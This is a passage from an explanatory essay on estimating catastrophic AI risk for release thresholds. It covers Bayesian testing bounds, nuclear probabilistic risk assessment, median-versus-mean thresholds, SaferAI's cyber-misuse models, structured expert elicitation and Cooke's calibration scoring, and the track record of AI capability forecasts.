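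*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Littlewood, Bloomfield and others developed for safety-critical software, requires her to commit to only one point on the curve. She states how confident she is, before testing, that the rate is no higher than some low value ε. The analyst then considers every curve consistent with that statement and reports the most pessimistic result. For small rates, the highest probability that the next trial fails after n clean ones is approximately

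ε + c/n

where c depends only on her prior confidence. It is about 0.04 if she was 90% confident and 0.28 if she was 50% confident. With ε at 1 in 100,000, she can get below 1 in 10,000 with about 440 clean trials in the first case and 3,100 in the second.

The most pessimistic curve in the first case puts the remaining 10% of her confidence on a failure rate of about 1 in 420. A system with that rate has a fair chance of surviving 440 trials but would fail far too often afterwards.

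The saving comes from the prior confidence, which must be justified by something other than the tests. An engineer may be able to justify it for a short program whose logic she can check line by line. Nobody can check a language model this way, so the method seems better suited to simpler software around the model, such as a system that restricts dangerous functions to vetted customers. Trials without failures also never lower the bound below ε, so an assessor who will vouch only for 1 in 1,000 cannot establish a bound of 1 in 10,000 by testing.

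### The precedent from nuclear power

American regulators used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In the 1960s, experts recognised that a melting core could breach the barriers of a large reactor, and regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first systematic attempt to calculate the probability.

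Serious accidents were too few to estimate their probability by counting, so a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen calculated it from the probabilities of smaller events. *Event trees* follow an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, through the success or failure of each safety system. *Fault trees* work backwards from the failure of a system to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. The team had operating records for many parts and used judgement for the rest. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

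In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because the team could not properly estimate failures with a common cause, such as a fire that disables several safety systems at once. The committee still considered the basic method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. In January 1979 the commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

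Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. So the study had ranked the dangers usefully, even though its error bounds were too narrow.

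In its 1986 safety goals, the commission specified that analysts should use mean estimates when comparing a plant's risk with the commission's numerical objectives, a choice that can determine whether a system passes. It later adopted a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage.

### Below the threshold on the median, above it on the mean

Suppose a developer's assessors describe the yearly rate of some serious harm from a model with a *lognormal* curve, which means that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Analysts often use lognormal curves for rates that are the product of several uncertain factors. The median is 3 in 100,000, so the assessors think the true rate is equally likely to be above or below that figure. The 95th percentile is 20 times higher, so they see a 5% chance that the rate exceeds 6 in 10,000.

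These two figures determine the whole curve. The spread of the logarithm is σ = ln 20 / 1.645 ≈ 1.82, and

mean = median × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 0.00003 × 5.25 ≈ 0.00016

The chance that the rate is above 1 in 10,000 is about 25%.

| Summary of the curve | Yearly rate | Position against a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 in 100,000 | Below |
| Mean | About 1.6 in 10,000 | Above |
| 95th percentile | 6 in 10,000 | Above |

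The model passes if the threshold applies to the median and fails if it applies to the mean, and both results are correct. The mean is so much higher because more than half of it comes from the upper tail, the 5% of the distribution above 6 in 10,000. A threshold of "1 in 10,000" is therefore incomplete until whoever sets it specifies which summary it applies to, such as the median or the mean.

There is a good case for using the mean, because it equals the assessors' overall probability of the harm in the coming year. But it depends heavily on the part of the curve they know least about. If they had put the 95th percentile at 10 times the median instead of 20, the mean would have been about 8 in 100,000 and the model would have passed. It would have passed with any multiple below about 13. A developer that understates its uncertainty, as the Lewis committee found the Reactor Safety Study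 had done, can therefore pass a model that would otherwise fail.

A median rule removes that temptation, but it lets a developer that has hardly studied a danger pass as easily as one that has studied it for years, if both have the same median estimate. Under a mean rule, research that narrows the curve can help a model to pass. A third option is to require, say, 90% confidence that the rate is below the threshold. The model in the example fails that test too, because its assessors are only 75% confident.

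The width of the curve also shows how much the assessors should learn from an attack. If one occurred in the first year, Bayes' theorem would raise their mean from 1.6 in 10,000 to about 1 in 230. Someone certain that the rate was exactly 1.6 in 10,000 would not change her estimate. Both would have given the same probability for the first year, so a developer that publishes only that probability leaves out how much an attack would change its estimate.

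### How researchers build risk models for AI

The nuclear analysts had operating records for pumps and valves, whereas AI analysts mostly have benchmark scores. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats these scores as inputs to a risk model, not as a replacement for its output. Analysts still have to work out what the scores imply about an attacker's chances of success.

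Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, first tried this for one step of one attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that tricks its way into a large company's systems, installs malware and then steals data or demands a ransom. The researchers wanted to know how much a language model would improve the group's chance of creating and deploying the malware.

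The measured input was the difficulty of the 40 hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark. Its creators recorded how long the fastest human team took on each task, and models seldom solve a slow task while failing the quicker ones. The probabilities were all judgements. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts then estimated the chance with each of a series of increasingly capable models. The hardest task the first model could solve had taken the fastest team 7 minutes, the next 42 minutes, and so on up to five and a half hours.

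The experts' answers implied a 30–35% chance of success with early-2025 models, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. These estimates come from very few people, since only seven experts answered every question and the researchers had to discard the answers of two who had misread what was asked.

The uncertainty at the upper end came largely from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One group thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other replied that real malware development involves many connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles shows little about it. Adding more puzzles to the benchmark would not settle this. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that more closely resemble the real step, such as trials in which people attempt it with and without a model.

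SaferAI then built models of nine complete attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), each model has the form

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team calculated an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success for each step. For the baseline without AI, it used records of past incidents, case studies, and reports from security companies and governments. An expert reviewed each model.

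The measured inputs for AI were scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Nine human experts judged what those scores would mean for one of the attacks, ransomware against a small company. For the other attacks, language models took the experts' place, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible ones. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges to produce a curve for yearly damage.

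The best AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage above the baseline in seven of the nine models. A hypothetical system that could complete both benchmarks raised it significantly further. The increase came mainly from more attempts in some attacks, and from a higher chance of success or greater damage in others. The team does not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but hopes that publishing them will help experts pinpoint where they disagree.

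The results are also of little use for judging the value of a developer's safeguards, because the models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. To use these figures in a release decision, a company would have to add its own estimate of how often its safeguards fail.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving thresholds from models of this kind, using *Bayesian networks*, which SaferAI also uses. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. When analysts get new evidence about one variable, they can recalculate the probabilities of all the others. For instance, an unexpected rise in losses from phishing would make it more likely that AI-written messages are getting past company filters.

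In their scheme, benchmarks, attacks by specialist testers and other evaluations supply the measured probabilities. Someone has to judge the probability of any link that lacks such data. Their case study breaks AI-assisted phishing down into measurable variables, but they deliberately propose no definitive threshold, so their work offers a method for setting one. They think thresholds should be quantitative even under uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one.

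### A trial that measured one link

Biology has a direct measurement of the kind SaferAI recommends, from a randomised trial published in February 2026. The trial assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from language models. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

The result gives no sign that the models helped people finish, but it does not rule out a large effect. The percentages correspond to 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have greatly reduced the success rate or almost tripled it.

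On the mixed reading, an assessor combines this result with what she already believed. Suppose she had expected a model to double a novice's chance of success, with a 5% chance of more than a sixfold increase. After the trial, she would still be uncertain, but her central estimate would fall to an increase of about a quarter, with a 5% chance of more than a 2.7-fold increase.

The assessor should apply the new estimate only to cases that she considers exchangeable with the trial. The participants were novices using models from mid-2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, and a group planning an attack might choose more capable people and persist for longer. The trial reduces uncertainty about one link in a risk model for one generation of systems. The assessor must still judge how many groups would try and what would happen if one succeeded.

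### Missing scenarios, shared causes and false precision

A risk model covers only the scenarios that people thought to include. SaferAI chose its nine scenarios partly because similar attacks had been common in the past, which is a sensible way to find data but tends to exclude attacks that only AI would make possible. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a scenario called "other" and assigning it a probability too. This makes the omission visible, although no trial can measure it. Like a small doubt about a safety case, this category can determine whether the estimated risk exceeds the threshold. For example, a 5% chance of having missed a scenario with a rate of 1 in 500 adds 1 in 10,000 to the mean.

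Even a complete list can give the wrong total if people react to events. A profitable type of attack attracts more attackers, while companies that lose money to it improve their defences. Experts who are asked directly for the total yearly damage may allow for such reactions without anybody having to model them. But the question is so broad that they may have different events in mind, and a reader cannot see which step they disagree about. It seems best to get both estimates and investigate any large difference.

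Dependence between steps can make an attack much more likely to succeed than the average chances at each step suggest. Suppose an attack has five steps and a tenth of criminal groups are skilled. A skilled group has a 70% chance of success at each step and an unskilled group 10%, so the average chance at each step is 16%. Multiplying the five averages together gives about 1 in 9,500. But skilled groups complete all five steps 17% of the time, so the average chance of completing the attack across all groups is about 1 in 60.

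SaferAI's pilot study addressed this by defining the chance at each step as conditional on success at the earlier ones. The arithmetic is then correct, provided the experts think conditionally. In this example, they would have to raise their estimate from 16% at the first step to about 70% at the fifth, because a group that has already completed four steps is almost certainly skilled. Few people are likely to make so large an adjustment unprompted.

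The assessors' errors can also have a common cause. Suppose that four uncertain factors multiply to give a rate, and that each has a 95th percentile three times its median. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the 95th percentile of the rate is 9 times its median. If all four estimates depend on the same mistaken assumption, the 95th percentile is 81 times the median. With a median rate of 3 in 100,000, the mean is about 7 in 100,000 if the errors are unrelated, which is below a threshold of 1 in 10,000. If they share a cause, the mean is about 1 in 1,000, or about ten times the threshold, although no individual estimate has changed. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent, so their ranges may well be too narrow.

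A sceptic may also object that if nobody knows the rate, nobody knows the curve either, so drawing one only adds false precision. Some evidence supports this worry. In SaferAI's comparison, the language models that stood in for experts gave narrower ranges than the humans did, especially for AI systems more capable than any that existed. Evidence about those systems is the most limited, so the narrow ranges for them probably reflect overconfidence.

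The objection is right that the curve isn't precise to the second decimal place, but the curve is still useful. In the lognormal example, the assessors' verdict changes when the 95th percentile is about 13 times the median, and they could publish that ratio. A critic would then only have to decide whether the uncertainty is clearly larger or smaller than that, without accepting their exact curve. If the ratio is close to 13, the assessors cannot tell whether the mean is below the threshold.

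### Whether a risk estimate should decide

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered whether companies should use risk thresholds when risk estimates are so uncertain. Their main argument for using them is that a risk threshold concerns the harm society cares about, whereas a capability is only a proxy for that harm. A company can also set the same limit for different dangers, so that it does not spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while tolerating a much larger biological risk. And if it fixes the limit in advance, it cannot decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an inconvenient estimate.

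Koessler and colleagues regard the unreliability of the estimates as the main objection. A company that cannot change its threshold has a reason to lower its estimate instead, and this is easy because the process is subjective. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require outside assessors and have different people estimate different steps. Dividing the steps would make it harder for one person to manipulate the overall estimate, but the assessors would have to condition on the same earlier steps.

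Whoever sets a threshold must also decide whether it covers the total risk or only the increase caused by the model. If each company counts only the risk it adds to that from its competitors' models, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that level, and set its capability threshold there. In day-to-day decisions it would rely mainly on the capability threshold. They also favour a safety margin, which should be larger when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

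This seems sensible, but the uncertainty in the risk model carries over to a capability threshold derived this way. If the company uses the mean, a wider curve will usually lead to a lower capability threshold. A reader who sees only the resulting test score cannot tell how much of the caution comes from the central estimate and how much from uncertainty, so the company should publish the calculation too.

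Experts appear to hold similar views. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The idea that risk thresholds should inform release decisions scored an average of 1.22. Respondents agreed about as strongly that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23), and more strongly that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

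Respondents strongly supported further scrutiny of a system that exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). The average response to a strict rule against releasing such a system was exactly 0. A rough estimate can be good enough to trigger scrutiny, since a false alarm leads only to some extra testing, while a ban may make a company lose a product.

The survey is suggestive at best, because fewer than half of the people invited took part and the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. It is also not fully independent support for the earlier advice, because Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers. Schuett and colleagues found a difference that bears on whether companies will follow that advice. Respondents outside the private sector moderately favoured basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), but those in the private sector, where companies write the thresholds now in use,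 were on average very slightly against it (−0.08).

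## Whether expert probabilities are accurate enough to use

Many of the specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues thought that reliable methods of estimating AI risk are lacking. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates. The two computer scientists reissued the essay in October 2026 because public debate was relying more on probabilities of catastrophe, which they considered no more rigorous than before. They do not object to forecasting in general. They think it is usually good to be quantitative, and Narayanan advises a project that collects experts' forecasts about AI.

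The essay is about human extinction, but most of its argument applies to any catastrophe without a precedent. Astronomers have counted thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how frequency depends on size, so they can estimate how often catastrophic ones will occur. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable cases or theory for AI, which leaves only personal judgement.

Judgements of AI risk differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that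 four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

### Why a good record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is little evidence that a forecaster is accurate about very rare events, because errors about such events barely affect accuracy scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the better forecaster would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

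That figure is so large partly because the two forecast different events, and chance differences between their questions outweigh the difference between the forecasters. If both forecast the same events, somewhat more than 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every event also had a true probability below 1%, somewhat more than 1,000 would be enough. Errors in forecasting such unlikely events are therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests.

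But testing a forecaster takes more questions as the events become rarer. To detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, an examiner would need more than 100,000 questions about events rarer than that, all with known outcomes. Nobody has such a set for AI, so the objection still applies to probabilities as low as many risk thresholds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters lean towards high estimates. They think an unsure forecaster does best to answer from the top of her range, because someone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. This is not quite right, because she gets the best expected score by reporting her overall probability, which is the mean of her range. For the skewed ranges common in risk analysis, the mean is well above the median, but reporting it is not an exaggeration.

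Their point about who makes the forecasts is harder to answer. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and they then work among others who agree. Averaging their forecasts leaves any shared bias in place.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these numbers in public policy, because a government has to justify the burdens it imposes to people who may not share the forecaster's beliefs. They accept that companies may find such forecasts helpful. Their objection therefore does not apply to a developer's private use of a risk threshold, unless a regulator relies on the developer's estimate or the developer offers it to the public as a reason for trust.

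### Catastrophes that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difficulty begins before anyone assigns a probability, because analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI. With a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Economists call the inability to list all the possible outcomes *radical uncertainty*. It is worse than being unable to attach probabilities to known events, because probabilities have to add up to 1 over all the possibilities, including those missing from the list.

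Analysts also tend to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. To counter this, Carpenter and colleagues want people to invent catastrophes systematically. Their precedent is an exercise in which a US terrorism insurance programme gives insurers an imaginary attack. A car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular morning, with the wind from the south-west, and each insurer estimates its losses. For AI, they propose a repeating procedure:

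1. A team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the human or machine actions that could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates the probability of the event over a given period and the losses if it happened.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates in the light of real events.
4. The organisers combine the estimates, publish them with the story and commission another one.

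Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is sensible, since an author may become attached to her story. But in the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimate their losses, which they can work out from records of the property they cover. Under the new procedure, underwriters would also have to estimate a probability, and they would have no records to base it on.

A bomb has practically no chance of going off at exactly that corner and hour, so the useful estimate is for the whole class of attacks the story represents, and someone has to decide how wide that class is. Psychologists have found that vivid detail can make a story seem more likely, even though adding detail can never make it more likely. The procedure shrinks the scenario that Kaplan and Garrick called "other", but by an unknown amount, because nobody can tell from it how many catastrophes remain unimagined.

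Experts could instead report their ignorance separately. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. She knows that at least one of the six sides has a star, so her *belief* in rolling a star, which here means the evidence for it, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, since only two are known to be blank, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If she assumes that the hidden sides are like those she has seen, she will give a probability of 1/3.

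Experts can give the same probability on the basis of very different amounts of evidence. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have evidence that supports that outcome to degree 0.25 and contradicts it to degree 0.75. Or her evidence may support it to degree 0.001, contradict it to degree 0.003 and leave the rest unknown. The ratio of support to contradiction is one to three in both cases. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" was essentially a claim about plausibility, with no measure of the evidence in favour.

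Lohn's method would make such a statement more informative, but a board would still have to decide how to act on it. If belief in a catastrophe is 0.1% and its plausibility is 99.7%, the decision depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof.

### How to question a panel of experts

A company could simply send its staff a questionnaire, as Anthropic did in a survey that METR criticised. The answers may depend on how each person understood the question, which figure they saw first and what their manager thinks. Structured methods are designed to limit these effects, and differ mainly in when the experts talk to one another and who combines their answers.

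Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the *Delphi* method in the 1950s. It keeps the experts anonymous. A facilitator sends them a questionnaire, collects their answers and reasons, and sends everyone a summary. The experts then revise their answers, usually over two or more rounds, and the facilitator reports the median and the spread. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But answers can converge because people dislike being the outlier, and in that case a narrower spread doesn't show that the experts know more.

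In the *Sheffield framework*, experts first write down their judgements privately, usually as a median and a range. The facilitator displays these as curves, and the experts discuss why they differ. They then agree on one curve that describes what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The discussion brings out hidden assumptions, such as two people having different attackers in mind. The result also depends heavily on the facilitator, because a confident speaker can pull the final curve towards her own.

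In the *IDEA protocol* ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts discuss their estimates but do not have to agree. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. She gives the limits first so that she does not start from a best guess and just add a little on each side. The experts then see one another's anonymised answers, discuss them and each make a second estimate in private. An analyst combines the second estimates using a mathematical rule, often a simple average.

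Unlike these procedures, the mathematician Roger Cooke's *classical model* requires analysts to test how accurate the experts are. Analysts usually question the experts separately, and they include *calibration questions* from the same field, to which the analysts know the answers or soon will. The method treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), namely that true values fall inside her ranges as often as she says they will. Experts whose answers fit this hypothesis better get more weight on the questions of interest.

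### Ten questions with known answers

For each calibration question, an expert usually gives three figures: her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle one, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score measures how far her results depart from these shares. With M questions, expected shares pᵢ and observed shares sᵢ, the statistic is

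T = 2M Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose that she answers ten questions and that four true values fall outside her outer limits, two on each side. The other six divide equally around her medians, so the observed shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

T = 20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 6.2

If she were well calibrated, T would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. This p-value is her calibration score. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly about one time in ten. Analysts often treat scores below 0.05 as poor, so she passes, even though she missed four questions in ten when she should have missed about one.

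*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) warns that the chi-square approximation is poor with only ten questions. Calculated exactly, Cooke's score is about 0.06. Counting misses is a much stricter test, because a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more out of ten only 1.3% of the time. Cooke's score is more lenient here because it tests all four intervals, and the expert's results in the two inner ones are unremarkable. But a count of misses would never catch an expert whose medians are always too low.

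With ten questions, Cooke's score therefore does not reliably distinguish a poor expert from an unlucky one. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, with misses equally likely above and below the range, would fail by scoring below 0.05 in only about 54% of such tests. Twenty questions with the same proportions as in the example would lower the p-value to about 0.006. Cooke originally suggested eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

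The choice of calibration questions matters as much as their number. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions in the experts' own field that will resolve shortly after the session. They also want the calibration questions to have the same format as the questions of interest, since skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. For a biological threshold, a good calibration question might be how many novices will succeed in a laboratory trial whose results are due soon.

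The classical model works with quantities that can take a range of values. Cooke also proposed a version for the probabilities of distinct events, but it requires many more calibration questions and analysts have seldom used it. A developer that wants to test its experts this way would therefore do better to ask them for a range for an unknown rate, as the mixed reading suggests, than for the probability of a single attack.

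### Whether to give better experts more weight

Most experts do badly on these tests. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate. It would seem obvious to rely mainly on the accurate minority.

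In the classical model, an expert's weight depends on her calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrower. The analyst can also give no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off. Narrow ranges add little to an expert's weight if the true values often fall outside them, because calibration scores usually differ between experts by far more than information scores do.

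Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weighting had a better combined score than a simple average in all but one of those 33 studies. But that comparison used the same questions to choose the weights and to test them, which favours performance weighting. An ideal test would use the questions the panel had to answer, such as the future cost of a disease, but the answers to these rarely become known.

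Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible 80/20 split. In these tests, performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would do this well about one time in a thousand.

Performance weighting's advantage over the simple average came from narrower ranges. On the new questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative, but their average calibration score was about a quarter lower. That trade-off may be acceptable when estimating the cost of a disease, but it is less attractive for a catastrophe threshold, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the high rates that contribute most to the mean.

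Earlier researchers tested performance weighting by leaving out one question at a time. They reached conflicting conclusions, and some found no significant advantage. Cooke argues that this test is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and that ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their average is the correct 50%. If the analyst leaves out a tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The weighted forecast for heads then rises to 68%, even though the toss it is used to predict was a tail.

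The coin example is convincing, but Colson and Cooke's own test also has limits. With ten calibration questions, each division leaves only two for the test. In one study, on San Diego, performance weighting did worse than the simple average however they divided the questions. Cooke invented the method being tested, but he and Colson publish detailed results for every study, so others can check them.

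The simple average of the experts' judgements had a calibration score above 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies, while most of the individual experts did not reach that level. The studies asked too few questions for this to prove that the average is well calibrated, but a developer without enough good calibration questions can reasonably give its experts equal weight.

Combining expert judgements has to mean averaging the experts' probabilities rather than the limits of their ranges. Suppose that one expert's 90% range for a quantity is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90. Averaging the limits gives a range of 45 to 55, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probability curves gives a curve with two peaks, which preserves the disagreement. In the 33 studies, combinations made by averaging percentiles, such as these limits, had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 cases. Organisations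 can easily average the limits by accident, because it only takes a spreadsheet with a column for each limit.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

These studies mostly concerned matters such as food safety, volcanoes and health policy, but AI experts now have a record too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose outcomes are now known. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

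Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters' predictions were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, but not clearly more accurate than extrapolating current trends.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) is the best-known study of a risk close to those in safety frameworks. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

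The experts also considered a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against users who try to trick them and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists, the condition that raised the estimate fivefold, until after 2030. The Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

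An expert who held both medians, 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the capability, could consistently give the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once she learned that it had arrived, she would have had to raise her estimate to about 1.5% to be consistent. But when the Institute asked another group about such an outbreak several months later, the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the people were different and the new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, it suggests that experts' answers to "what if" questions may be a poor guide to what experts will believe when the condition comes true.

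Forecasts of coding ability also proved too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel to forecast the best score any model would reach on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

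This error is less serious than a five-year gap makes it seem. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them. The 95% confidence interval for 5 successes out of 15 runs from about 12% to 62%, so another set of equally hard problems could easily have produced a score near the forecast for 2026.

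The panel came closer on METR's *80% time horizon*, which requires a model to succeed four times out of five instead of half the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed. Nearly all the increase the panel expected by the end of the year had therefore happened with more than seven months left.

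Not every forecast has been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks of research and mathematics and fairly close on two others. The exception was Cybench, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. This error matters because SaferAI's models of cyber risk use Cybench scores as an input.

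### From capability to rare harm

By contrast, forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in the randomised laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with a model would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. For novices with only the internet, the median forecast was 12% and the actual figure was 6.6%.

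The virologists knew the laboratory work best, but their median forecast for novices with a model, 40%, was the least accurate. The superforecasters' median was 16%. This is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge, because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

Experts have thus tended to expect models to pass difficult tests later than they did and, on this occasion, overestimated how much models would help people in practice. The first error lowers an estimate of risk and the second raises it, so an expert could arrive at a good figure for the yearly risk without anyone knowing that the errors had cancelled out.

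All these forecasts concern what models or their users can do in the near future. They help a developer decide when to prepare safeguards, and their errors are a reason to test often and prepare early. A risk threshold requires an estimate of how often serious harm will follow once a model has the relevant ability and its safeguards are in place. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term catastrophe. The Institute concludes that this accuracy provides limited evidence about whose estimates of long-term risks to trust.

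Waiting for the outcome will not help much either. If one expert puts the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, it would take nearly 250 years without such an epidemic to favour the first estimate by 20 to 1, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

Evidence about the steps leading to a catastrophe arrives sooner than evidence about the catastrophe itself. After learning the result of the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues' second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial also served as a calibration question, although nobody had designed it as one. Developers could ask experts to predict the results of many such trials, as well as how long safeguards will withstand paid attackers and how many misuse attempts monitoring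 will detect. Experts who did well would deserve more trust on those steps of a risk model, but their estimates of how many people will attempt mass murder would remain almost untested.

### What "unlikely" means

Since the numbers are so uncertain, a developer may prefer to describe risk in words, which the EU Code of Practice allows. But people can agree on a phrase without noticing that they mean different probabilities by it. In 1951, an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to prepare the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

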